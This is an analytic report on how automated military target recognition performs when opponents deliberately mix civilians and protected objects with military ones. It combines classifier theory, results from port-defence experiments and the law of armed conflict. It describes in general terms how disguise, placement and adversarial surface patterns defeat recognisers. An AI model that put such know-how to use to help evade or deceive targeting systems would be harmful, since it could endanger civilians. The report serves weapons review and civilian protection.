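# How automated target recognition performs when protected people and objects are deliberately mixed with military ones

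## Target recognition, protected status and the three forms of mixing

Automated target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or person. Armed forces have worked on it since the 1960s. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) date its main methods roughly by decade: statistical pattern recognition in the 1970s, comparison with stored templates in the 1980s, and from the 2010s deep neural networks, which learn to recognise each class from many labelled examples. Armed forces want the software mostly because drones, satellites and radars deliver more data than analysts can look through, and because picking out possible targets automatically shortens the time between seeing something and firing at it.

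An opponent who mixes protected people and objects with military ones can make those labels wrong, or leave them correct but useless for deciding whether to attack. People and objects are protected when the law of armed conflict forbids directing attacks at them, as with civilians, medics, wounded soldiers and hospitals. How well recognition works under such mixing matters to people who review weapons or work to protect civilians, and asking the question properly takes some knowledge of both the technology and the law.

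### From sensor to output

Automated target recognition starts with an image from a video camera, an infrared camera, or a radar that builds a picture of the ground from its own echoes. Software then searches the image for regions that might hold an object (detection) and assigns each a class label (classification). *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013), a doctoral thesis whose applications include radar target recognition, divides classification into two stages. The software first reduces an image to a short list of numerical features, and a rule learned from labelled training images then assigns those features to a category. Many current detectors do everything in one neural network. One example is the YOLO family, which Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested on military footage in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic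 Target Detection and Recognition*. These networks take in a whole image and output bounding boxes and class probabilities together.

Either way, people choose the list of classes and supply the examples. Kayser and Pletsch quote Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, as saying that the training data has to closely resemble operational conditions. That is difficult in war because the other side influences those conditions.

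Each label comes with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score may not be an accurate probability, so if a hundred objects score 0.9 for "truck", the number that are trucks could differ from ninety. The designer or user sets a threshold, and the system reports only objects that score at or above it.

The system's output may flag items of interest on an analyst's screen, recommend a course of action, or set off a weapon with no further human input. For weapons of the last kind, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, proposed in a 2019 discussion paper that governments build rules around the "target profile", the set of conditions under which the system applies force. Its plainest example is the landmine. A mine that goes off under more than 10 kg has a profile that includes people and many other things, while an anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kg has a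 narrower one. A neural network's profile is far more elaborate but involves the same trade-off, because a narrow profile misses targets that look slightly unusual and a crude one includes things nobody meant to hit.

A false positive is a protected object labelled as military, and a miss is a military object labelled as protected or not detected at all. An invented example shows the tension between the two. Four military and six civilian trucks drive past a camera, and the software scores each for the class "military truck". The military trucks score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45, and the civilian trucks score 0.75, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

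| Threshold | Military trucks found | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0 of 6 |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because one civilian truck scores higher than two of the military ones. Choosing a row means deciding which error is worse, and the software does not determine that. If the opponent repaints the military truck that scored 0.85 so that it scores 0.35, a user with a threshold of 0.5 misses two military trucks instead of one. Finding all four again requires lowering the threshold to about 0.3, which flags half the civilian traffic.

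The same trade-off appears in measured data. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how a port might spot uncrewed attack boats that pass for pleasure craft. One of his alarms goes off when a boat approaches the port faster than boats of its apparent class normally do. Raising the speed cutoff for recreational craft from 10.9 to 14.1 knots lowered false alarms on real recreational traffic from 10.4% to 8.8%, but also lowered detection of simulated 20-knot attacks from 95.1% to 90.3%.

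### What the law protects, and what a label leaves out

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, sets out the legal categories. Parties to a conflict may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances; every other object is civilian. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers become immune when wounds, sickness or surrender take them out of the fight. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person must be presumed to be a civilian if there is doubt about their status.

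Applying the categories is harder, because status depends on conduct and use, and both can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them, but if he means to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses protection while he does so. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. To a sensor, a soldier bending to lay down a rifle may also look much like one about to shoulder it. States disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk.

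Objects change status too. A hotel becomes a military objective while it houses troops. A school used as a barracks can also become one, then regain its protection when the troops leave. A civilian van that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way.

Identifying a vehicle as a truck doesn't establish that it may be attacked. Software can often recognize a truck by its shape, but whether the truck may be attacked depends on what it is currently doing for the enemy and what anyone would gain by destroying it. Liezenga and colleagues encountered this difference by accident when they set out to test detectors trained on civilian pictures against military video. Because the civilian data had no class for tanks, they merged everything on wheels or tracks, including tanks, cars and vans, into one class called "vehicle". They merged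 the labels of one of the training sets in the same way, including its ambulance label, so a detector that called an ambulance a vehicle would have been scored as correct. The team acknowledges that a human operator would have to judge what threat a detected vehicle or person posed, and adds that it never meant these models for operational use.

Some designs also have the machine judge whether a target may lawfully be attacked. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a 2025 paper, describes an imagined scenario in which an AI assistant tells its operator that a hostile convoy has passed certain coordinates and now counts as a valid target. The operator checks this and approves. Because the assistant supplies a conclusion about lawfulness as well as a label and a position, any remaining protection depends on how thorough the operator's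 check is.

How much a correct label helps in judging whether an object is a military target depends on the class of object. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature (tanks, warships, military radars) from those that become military through location, purpose or use. For the first kind, a correct label largely settles the legal question, since hardly any tank is a civilian object. It settles very little for the second kind, because a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could just as well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's paper, which argues for a treaty, covers weapons that select and strike targets without a person, but not software that only advises one. Its point about trucks also applies to advisory software, although a person then still has the chance to supply the information the label lacks.

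### Placement, disguise and deceptive pattern

Mixing means deliberately placing protected and military objects together, or making them look alike, so that an attacker cannot tell them apart or cannot strike one without the other. It takes three forms, which defeat recognition in different ways.

Placement is mixing by location, in which a force puts protected people or objects beside military ones, or moves military ones among them. For example, a force might park a rocket launcher in the courtyard of an occupied block of flats. The software may label the launcher correctly and with high confidence, but the image does not show the families indoors, and the correct label does not determine whether a strike would be lawful. Placement can also affect the label itself if the model relies on an object's surroundings to identify it, which is known as context dependence.

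Disguise is mixing by appearance, in which a force makes a military object look like a protected one to both people and machines. The Houthi movement in Yemen has attacked merchant shipping in the Red Sea with explosive-carrying uncrewed boats. Reifschneider collects reports that some of these were converted fishing boats of a kind seen daily along that coast. Some carried dummies that can pass for a crew from a distance.

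A deceptive pattern is a marking or surface change that misleads a trained model but looks normal to a person. In the standard demonstration, researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a sign-reading model classified it as a speed limit sign, although a human driver would still have stopped.

How much a human reviewer helps therefore depends on the form of mixing. A reviewer who looks at the image has a good chance of spotting a deceptive pattern, but a much smaller chance of spotting a disguise, which also fools people. When protected people or objects and military ones are placed close together, the system identifies them correctly, but the reviewer still has a hard decision to make.

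All three forms of mixing are deliberate, unlike ordinary closeness. A town with a military base has soldiers in its cafés and army lorries at its traffic lights, but nobody put them there to confuse an attacker. A working port has fishing boats and yachts in its approaches all day. Ordinary closeness can still cause many errors. Reifschneider cites a simulation of port defence in which a small attacking boat became harder to intercept as harmless traffic grew. But this traffic does not respond to the recogniser, so a tester can record a few weeks of it and get a fair estimate of the error rate. An opponent who mixes on purpose can learn which errors the system makes and cause more of them, and past data may then be of little use in predicting the error rate in the next attack.

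Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys among the permitted ruses of war, but it forbids using the presence or movement of civilians to shield military objectives from attack. It also forbids perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status. Netting that makes a tank look like a hedge, or an inflatable tank in a field, may fool the same software, but neither counts as mixing here because no protected object is involved. Deceptive patterns fit these categories less neatly, since the treaty's drafters in 1977 had human observers in mind.

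### What public tests have measured

The ideal evidence would be a trial that tested a military recogniser on scenes an opponent had deliberately mixed, and counted false positives and misses for each form of mixing. Four searches of arXiv, the open server where much machine-learning research first appears, found no such trial. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover news or the wider web, and armies may hold unpublished results.

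The published data sets mostly lack either civilian objects or scenes arranged by an opponent. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests a detector on vehicles under netting and foliage, but all 15 of its classes are military, so it cannot measure how often the detector mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The drone-video benchmark in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) has 119 videos and three classes, again all military. *AutoDetect* (2025) includes civilian cars alongside military trucks and tanks in a small set of 1,456 images, but it studies sabotage of the training data. *SAMChat* (2025), which presents a model that describes overhead imagery, adds 100 civilian images to check whether the model would call them military. This tests for false positives under ordinary conditions, with no opponent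 arranging the scenes.

Reifschneider's port study comes closest. He trained three detectors on pictures of ships and boats, and they found undisguised attack boats 91–96% of the time. He then digitally added deceptive patterns to the boats' hulls in the images. Patterns made with knowledge of the model, or of a closely related one, hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts. In 420 attempts, the patterns never caused a detector to label an attack boat as a harmless one, although each rate is based on a few dozen images and a single method of making the pattern.

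He did not test disguise, the likelier route to a harmless label. He assumed that it works and asked whether a boat's movement would still reveal it as an attacker. He took recorded tracks of real vessels and replaced the last stretch with a simulated attack. An alarm that combined speed with rate of approach caught 93–94% of direct attacks at 15–20 knots by boats posing as recreational craft, but only 27% of attackers that came in at 20 knots on a slanting, spiral course. It also gave false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless approaches and on 12.3% of recreational ones, the traffic that a fast disguised boat would imitate. Every trial was digital, with position reports from ships' transponders standing in for radar. The defended object was a port, so the work bears on whether guards would notice an attacker and only indirectly on whether an attacker would spare civilians.

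Estimates of how a fielded recogniser performs under deliberate mixing therefore rest on indirect evidence. Theory describes the limits on how well a classifier can separate two classes that look alike, and legal analysis sets out each side's legal obligations when objects are mixed. Laboratory experiments measure how backgrounds, look-alikes and deceptive patterns affect mostly civilian models, and a smaller number of studies test direct recognition of protected emblems and people. Acceptance tests show what armies check before they buy, and experiments with reviewers show how people handle a machine's suggestions. The record of recent wars involves real opponents but seldom includes a reliable count of errors.

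## What theory says a classifier can and cannot separate

Theory can show which of these failures would remain however good the model became. The answer depends on the form of mixing, because each form causes a different mathematical problem. Disguise removes information from the sensor data. Placement can make most alarms false even when every object is as recognisable as before. A deceptive pattern leaves the information in the data but makes the model rely on the wrong part of it. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrative and don't describe any fielded system.

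### Disguise and the overlap bound

In the earlier example of ten trucks, one civilian truck outscored two military ones. The best threshold for those scores is about 0.42. At that threshold, the model finds all four military trucks and flags two of the six civilian ones, so the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to one third. A better model might lower that sum by scoring the same trucks differently. How far the sum can fall depends on how much the two classes overlap in the sensor data itself.

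Let P be the probability distribution of sensor readings from protected objects, and M the distribution from military ones. A reading can be a single image, or an image together with a radar return and whatever else the sensors record. Every recogniser, however complicated inside, ends up dividing the possible readings into those it labels military and those it does not. Let A stand for the readings it labels military. The false-positive rate is then P(A), the probability that a protected object produces a reading in A, and the miss rate is 1 − M(A). Adding the two gives:

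false-positive rate + miss rate = 1 − [M(A) − P(A)]

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that M(A) − P(A) can take for any choice of A. It is 0 when the two classes produce identical readings and 1 when they never produce the same reading. This gives the overlap bound:

false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

A recogniser reaches this minimum if it labels a reading as military exactly when military objects produce that reading more often than protected ones do. More training data or a larger network can bring a poor recogniser closer to the minimum but cannot lower the minimum itself. The same limit applies to a person who sees only that data.

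If a fraction λ of the military objects imitates protected ones perfectly, the readings from military objects follow the mixture (1 − λ)M + λP. The disguised share adds nothing to the difference between the classes for any choice of A, so TV falls to (1 − λ)TV. If TV was 0.98 and half the military objects adopt the disguise, it falls to 0.49, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.51. A user who tolerates a 1% false-positive rate will therefore miss at least half the military objects.

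Lowering the threshold to catch the disguised objects also flags protected ones. The two produce the same readings, so any rule flags the same share of both. To find 90% of all the military objects in this example, a classifier has to flag every undisguised one and 80% of the disguised ones, and it therefore also flags 80% of the protected objects.

Few disguises are perfect, but the bound also covers imperfect ones. If the disguised objects still differ from protected ones by a TV of 0.3, the overall TV can be as high as 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.64, and the minimum sum of errors falls from 0.51 to 0.36.

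In practice, nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between real military and civilian traffic. A test of one recogniser shows only that the classes are at least as separable as that recogniser's results. Poor results therefore don't prove that the classes are inseparable, since a better model might exist. The bound is more useful for judging proposed remedies, because a remedy that adds no new information about the object cannot help against a perfect disguise.

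### Placement and the weight of numbers

Placing protected objects among military ones does not necessarily change how any of them look. Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of protected ones. The table shows what share of its alarms would be correct in two settings.

| Military objects | Protected objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
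|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |

The recogniser is equally accurate in both rows. When an opponent moves ten launchers from an open plain into a city, only the number of protected objects around them changes, but two out of three alarms are now false. For 98% of alarms to be correct again, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.02%. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 15,000 independent pictures of protected objects without a single mistake. This follows from a common statistical rule that zero errors in n independent trials supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate no higher than about 3/n.

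The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of protected objects in a scene. With 30 in view and a 2% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, if the errors are independent. Errors are seldom independent, because all 30 objects stand in the same light and haze, at much the same angle to the same camera, and the model was trained on the same images for all of them. If those images didn't include the local make of minibus, the model may well misclassify every minibus in the street.

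Suppose that conditions in one scene out of 20 raise the model's false-positive rate to 21%, while in the other 19 it is 1%. The average is still 2%. The chance of at least one false alarm among 30 objects drops from 45% to about 30%, but each scene with the higher rate now produces about six false alarms. A tester who samples scenes at random will meet such a scene one time in 20, whereas an opponent who has found out which conditions raise the rate can produce them every time.

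Placement can also change the label itself if the model uses context. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018), which the US Missile Defense Agency funded, proposed using an object's surroundings to help identify it. In its example, a sensor identifies one warhead with 99% confidence but cannot tell which of three types a second, blurred warhead is. The method adds knowledge of which types each of three fictional countries tends to launch, and which it launches together. The probability that the blurred warhead was of one particular type rose from 33% to 67% for one country and fell to 16% for another, although the sensor's reading of it stayed the same. When the sensor is confident, the method changes its reading little.

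This kind of correction makes sense when nobody has deliberately positioned the surrounding vehicles. If an unclear reading favours "military" by two to one, a vehicle in an area where half the vehicles are military has a 67% probability of being military. In a market where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the same reading gives 2%, so a launcher parked there may go unreported. In a column where nine vehicles in ten are military, it gives 95%, which puts a civilian bus there at risk. Laboratory experiments have looked for this effect in real networks, which learn about surroundings even when they are not explicitly trained to.

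### Deceptive patterns and the model's boundary

A classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible images, with "military" on one side. This boundary is close to the true one, the one a careful person would draw, where the training data had plenty of examples, but it can be far off elsewhere. Ordinary tests barely detect the gap because ordinary images rarely fall in it, but an opponent looks for images that do.

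Small changes can move an image a long way towards a model's decision boundary because an image contains so many pixels. Suppose a simple model computes a weighted sum of the brightness of 10,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights of plus or minus 0.01. Random changes of 0.02 per pixel mostly cancel out and shift the total by about 0.02. If changes of the same size all push the total in one direction, they shift it by 2, a hundred times as much, though a person may not notice either set of changes. The example shows only why good results under random disturbance are weak evidence about deliberate disturbance, because deep networks are far more complicated and a physical marking has to work despite changes in distance, angle and weather.

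The overlap bound hardly applies here, because a person can still recognize the patterned tank as a tank. Some rule could therefore classify the image correctly, and retraining on such images can bring the model closer to that rule. But the retrained model's new boundary has its own gaps, and no general result guarantees that a given amount of retraining will close them.

The gap is likely to be wider when a model relies on features that merely accompany what it is meant to detect. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Sari (2026), describes a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image-based target recognition. The weapon compares its camera images with features learned from examples, which stand in for the features that matter legally. Sari argues that the weapon's reliability depends on how well they do so. *The Role of Causal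 Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) treats a similar problem mathematically. It separates features that cause an outcome from spurious ones that are only correlated with it, and notes that the correlation changes once people adapt the spurious feature. For example, if most tanks in the training pictures were green, green paint would help a model recognise tanks, but it would stop helping if someone repainted them.

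### When the opponent responds to the rule

The share λ of disguised objects has so far been a fixed number, but an opponent chooses it with the recogniser in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) builds that choice into the theory. It begins with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor, but if the school admits children on that basis, parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books, and the number no longer predicts well.

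The model is a game with two players. Jury publishes a classification rule. Contestant sees it and may change his features before Jury classifies him. His payoff is 1 if he is accepted and −1 if he is rejected, minus an amount that depends on the change. If his original features would be rejected, he therefore changes them whenever he can get accepted by a change that subtracts less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that her label matches Contestant's true class, which depends on his original features. In target recognition, a military unit is a contestant that wants the label "protected".

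Suppose a recogniser scores every object from 0 to 10 by how civilian it looks, and labels everything at 5 or above as protected. In test recordings, all the military objects score below 4 and all the protected ones above 6, so the measured error is zero. Now suppose that raising an object's score by one point takes 0.5 units of effort, and that a military unit can spend just under 2. It can then raise the score by nearly four points, so every military object that starts above 1 can reach 5 and be labelled protected. The zero error measured on the recordings is therefore no guide to how the recogniser will perform once units disguise their objects.

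Jury can answer by raising the cutoff to 8. Military objects would then have to climb more than four points, which costs more than the label is worth, so they stay where they are. Protected objects between 6 and 8 can reach the cutoff at a cost of at most 1, so the rule again classifies every object correctly. Hardt and colleagues show that this approach works for a broad family of costs, in which the cost of a change depends only on the separate costs of the starting and finishing states. For that family, they give an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the best result Jury can achieve. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best result is computationally intractable in the worst case, under a standard assumption in computer science.

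In a war, the theory fails at the step where protected objects raise their scores to meet the cutoff. An ambulance driver does not know the cutoff and may have no way to look more civilian than he already does. With the cutoff at 8, the classifier therefore labels every protected object that scores between 6 and 8 "military". Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, studied this side effect in settings such as lending, where more cautious rules make honest applicants meet a higher standard. They call the resulting harm the social burden. In targeting, the harm can be far worse than a refused loan, because a civilian who fails the stricter test may be killed.

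Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their posts only slightly and when its assumptions about how hard posts are to change were wrong. But the researchers calculated the spammers' changes from a formula for that difficulty instead of observing how real spammers responded.

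Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. An armed force learns something about the rule each time one of its vehicles is hit and another is spared. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people keep trying to manipulate their features even when they don't know the current rule.

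*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that whoever runs a classifier sees only how people respond to the current rule, and cannot always infer how they would have responded to a different one. Footage collected while an army used one recogniser may therefore be a poor guide to how the next one will perform.

On this account, λ in the overlap bound is the share of military objects for which the protected label is worth more than the resources needed for a convincing disguise. The label is worth most when the attacker reliably spares whatever carries it, so an attacker who takes more care to respect protected status also gives an unscrupulous opponent more reason to imitate it.

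### Legal status is not in the image

In the classical strategic classification game, people can change their features but not their true class. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption, because the actions that change a person's features can also improve the outcome the classifier predicts. War involves both kinds of change. Soldiers who hide in a school change how they look to a sensor but remain lawful targets, while soldiers who surrender change their legal status, and an attacker must spare them. A recogniser trained to discount every sudden change towards looking protected will also discount genuine changes in status, such as surrender.

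Even an accurate label can be a poor basis for deciding whether to attack, because legal status depends on conduct, intent and circumstance, and a sensor records only some of the conduct. If ten of 100 identical grey vans on a road are taking soldiers to the front, a recogniser could label all 100 as vans without error. But the vans with soldiers produce the same readings as the others, so TV is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 1. Any rule that picks out 70% of the vans with soldiers also picks out 70% of the others, which is no better than choosing vans at random.

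The same gap affects training. A person labeling a picture sees only the picture, and can write "van" but not "van that the army requisitioned this morning". The opposing side could add such labels later from captured records or interrogations, but the model would then learn whatever visible features went along with them, perhaps the time of day or the road. These proxies stop working when the army changes its route.

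Lawyers have made related arguments. Hughes, of Lancaster University, argues in a book chapter from about 2019 that deep learning cannot comprehend context, and concludes that its use in target recognition can be lawful only in some very narrow circumstances. Newer models take in much more of a scene, so the claim about comprehension may weaken over time. A newer model would still fail on the vans, because the missing facts are not in its input. The ICRC likewise argues in its position paper that a generalised target profile does not capture well the subtle cues on which status by purpose or use depends. In a later working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people pose a risk to wounded, sick or surrendering combatants.

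When an object's status depends on its use, neither a person nor a machine can determine that status from one image. Human reviewers do better when they have other evidence, such as an intercepted radio message, a local informant, or the chance to watch a van unload. A machine with access to the same evidence could in principle use it too, so the theory does not establish that only people can judge status.

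### How far better evidence helps

Adding other kinds of sensor is the obvious remedy for disguise. In theory an extra sensor can never make two classes less separable, since the user can always ignore it. In the earlier example, half the military objects have a perfect visual disguise. If heat or radar readings separate these objects from protected ones with a TV of 0.6, the minimum sum of errors can fall from 0.51 to 0.21. This gain is large against a painted or dressed-up vehicle, but it shrinks as the opponent learns to imitate the second signal and disappears when the opponent uses a real civilian object. A requisitioned civilian van has a civilian van's shape, heat and radar return. A converted fishing boat like those Reifschneider describes also has roughly the same shape, heat and radar return as an ordinary one, unless a sensor can detect the explosives or the missing crew.

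Watching for longer can reveal what an object or person is doing, which is closer to the legal test. Suppose military vehicles stop under trees twice as often as civilian ones. Each independent observation of such a stop doubles the odds that the vehicle is military. In a street where one vehicle in a hundred is military, five such observations raise the probability from 1% to 24%, and ten raise it to 91%. Ten video frames of the same stop are not independent, so they count as roughly one observation. Drivers can also change their habits, much as the fast attackers in Reifschneider's simulation escaped most alarms by taking a slanting course. And because legal status changes with use, the evidence can go out of date.

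The most durable cues are those an opponent can fake or suppress only by giving up something it needs. In the spam study, Hardt and colleagues treated the length of a message as easy to change, because spammers can add words freely. Removing a link to malicious software, however, defeats the purpose of the message. Sari describes a military counterpart, the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, listens for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. The emission defines the class of target. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack, but the radar can no longer detect aircraft.

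Such cues are rarer for the objects that matter most in mixed settings. A rocket launcher reveals itself when it fires, but it may spend most of the day parked under a roof, and a truck full of soldiers doesn't need to emit anything. An attacker might instead require protected vehicles to display a cue that is hard to forge, such as a coded radio signal. This has the problem Milli and colleagues describe, because an ambulance would fail the test if its transmitter was broken or its hospital had never received one.

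Some military objects are hard to disguise as civilian. A destroyer looks little like a ferry, and for such classes λ stays near zero. Forces have largely chosen targets accordingly. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Those settings also contain few protected objects that could set off false alarms. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

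That restriction deals with the grey vans, but an object can be military by nature and still be easy to disguise. A mobile rocket launcher is a military objective whatever it is doing, and many launchers are mounted on lorry chassis. Sari observes that classifying rocket launchers as military objectives does not establish that a particular object is a launcher and not a lorry. The attacker still has to verify that, and the overlap bound applies to that judgement. Warships and large radars are easier cases because they are military by nature and look distinctive.

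### What a perfect label leaves open

Now suppose that TV is 1 and the recogniser makes no errors. It gives the same label to two identical rocket launchers, one in an empty field and the other in the courtyard from the earlier example, beside occupied flats. An attack on the first may be lawful and the same attack on the second unlawful, because the law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A rule that takes only the label as input must give the same answer for both launchers.

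Sari makes the corresponding legal point that no one can assess the expected harm or advantage without knowing the nature, function, location and immediate surroundings of the actual target. If a weapon finds its own target after launch, those facts become available only then.

A second recogniser could count the people nearby, and this may work well for people in the open. If it finds each visible person 95% of the time, it would find about 19 of 20 people in a courtyard. If the same 20 people are indoors, it would find none, and raising the 95% rate would make no difference. Their number has to come from other information, such as the time of day, how many people usually live in the building and whether they have been warned to leave.

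One option Sari considers is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. The weapon would then not have to weigh harm against advantage, but Sari thinks this would severely limit its usefulness. The approach also works only if the weapon detects the risk. In the courtyard, a weapon that looks only for visible people would not break off.

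## What the law requires of each side when objects are mixed

The side that parked the launcher in the courtyard must not use the families there as cover, and the side that wants to destroy it must check what it is and weigh the harm to the families. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). The United States and Israel never joined it, but some of its rules also bind states as customary law. *Human Shields*, an entry in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, counts the ban on using human shields among these customary rules.

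### Duties of the side that mixes

Article 51 of the Protocol bans using civilians as shields. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law distinguishes "active" shielding, in which a force moves civilians to a military target, from "passive" shielding, in which it moves the target to the civilians. Both are unlawful. According to the ICRC's commentary on customary law, *Rule 97. Human Shields*, a force commits shielding only if it puts civilians and military objectives together deliberately, with the specific aim of preventing an attack. The commentary cites a case from the former Yugoslavia, where captors held peacekeepers at ammunition bunkers and a radar site that NATO might have bombed.

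A commander who parks the launcher in the courtyard because it has the only hard ground nearby is therefore not shielding, though a drone overhead would record the same picture if he were. He may still breach Article 58, which requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and to move civilians away from those objectives. For hospitals and other medical units, Article 12 separately bans using them as shields under any circumstances.

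Disguise comes under the rules on perfidy and emblems. A force commits perfidy under Article 37 if it leads an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intends to betray that belief, and uses it to kill, injure or capture. An explosive boat crewed by dummies, like those in the reports Reifschneider collected, probably meets this definition if the blast kills a sailor. If the blast only damages the hull, Article 37 does not cover it. Article 38 bans misusing emblems whether or not this leads to death, injury or capture, so painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry breaks the ban even if the lorry never meets the enemy. Article 44 requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing one. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly.

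### Duties of the side that attacks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The presence of civilians does not make a military target immune, and an attack that is certain to kill civilians can still be lawful if it meets these conditions.

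The rules on doubt affect where a user can set a recogniser's threshold. In case of doubt, a person must be presumed to be a civilian under Article 50, and an object normally in civilian use, such as a house or school, must be presumed to be civilian under Article 52. Legally, it is therefore better to miss a military target than to mistake a civilian person or object for one, but the treaty gives no figure for how much doubt rules out an attack. In the earlier market example, an unclear reading left a 2% chance that a vehicle was military, and nobody could lawfully attack it on that basis. At 67%, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether an attack was lawful, and much would depend on what further checks were feasible.

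An attacker's conduct is judged by what he could reasonably have known. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, traces this standard, the Rendulic rule, to the trial of German generals in the Hostages Case after the Second World War. A pilot can see less of a wounded soldier's condition than an infantryman in the same trench can, so the pilot's duty to recognise it is lighter. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still mistakes a protected object for a military one has not necessarily broken the law. But once an army learns that its drones misread a certain pattern, that knowledge counts in judging its next attack.

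### Why one side's breach does not release the other

If the opponent moved the families into the flats on purpose, it violated the law, but under Article 51(8) the attacker still has the same duties towards them, including the duty to take precautions. Both sides can therefore be in breach at once. The families have done nothing to lose their protection. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, concludes that an attacker may not go ahead with a disproportionate strike by "transferring" responsibility for the extra deaths to the side that used the shields.

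*Addressing the use of human shield*, from GCSP, a policy centre in Geneva, notes that holding back to obey this rule may take extra effort and expose troops to higher risks. Shielding, like disguise, therefore works best against an attacker who follows the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether people who choose to act as shields keep their protection from attack. On one view, they take a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection while they do so, which would let an attacker leave them out of the proportionality calculation. Under the ICRC's narrower 2009 guidance, civilians who physically obstruct soldiers may be taking a direct part, but those whose presence only makes an air strike harder to justify are not. A recogniser can't help much here, because an image of people on a roof doesn't show whether they went there freely. According to the GCSP paper, many shields act under coercion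 or don't know that they are shields. An attacker with only the image would have to presume that everyone in it is protected.

### When the opponent interferes with the recogniser

The Protocol's drafters wrote no rule for deceptive patterns, and when one is used, it can be unclear which side is attacking. Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives a hypothetical example in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). The example is based on a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017, with a surface that made Google's image classifier identify it as a rifle with around 90% confidence, even when they turned it over. Kwik imagines an army called Alpha that guards an occupied town with automatic sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, has a market vendor give out such turtles, and the guns shoot dozens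 of villagers on their way home. Because Beta caused Alpha's guns to fire, each side may be able to claim that the other was the attacker, and then perhaps neither will carry out an attacker's duties.

Kwik resolves this by asking what Beta knew and wanted. He divides interference into five strategies, including deceptive patterns and sabotage of a model's training data. He uses "false positive" more broadly than this report has so far, to include errors that direct a system against its user's own troops.

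| What the opponent wants | Harm to the user's forces | Harm to civilians | Is the interference an attack by the opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that hit the user's own forces ("military false positive") | Intended | Known, risked or none | Yes |
| Errors that hit civilians ("civilian false positive") | Known, risked or none | Intended | Yes |
| Errors that waste fire, whatever it hits ("agnostic false positive") | Known, risked or none | Known, risked or none | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
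| Misses ("false negative") | None | None | No, though possibly yes if the effect on the user's operations is serious enough |
| A general loss of accuracy ("random drop") | Risked or none | Risked or none | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

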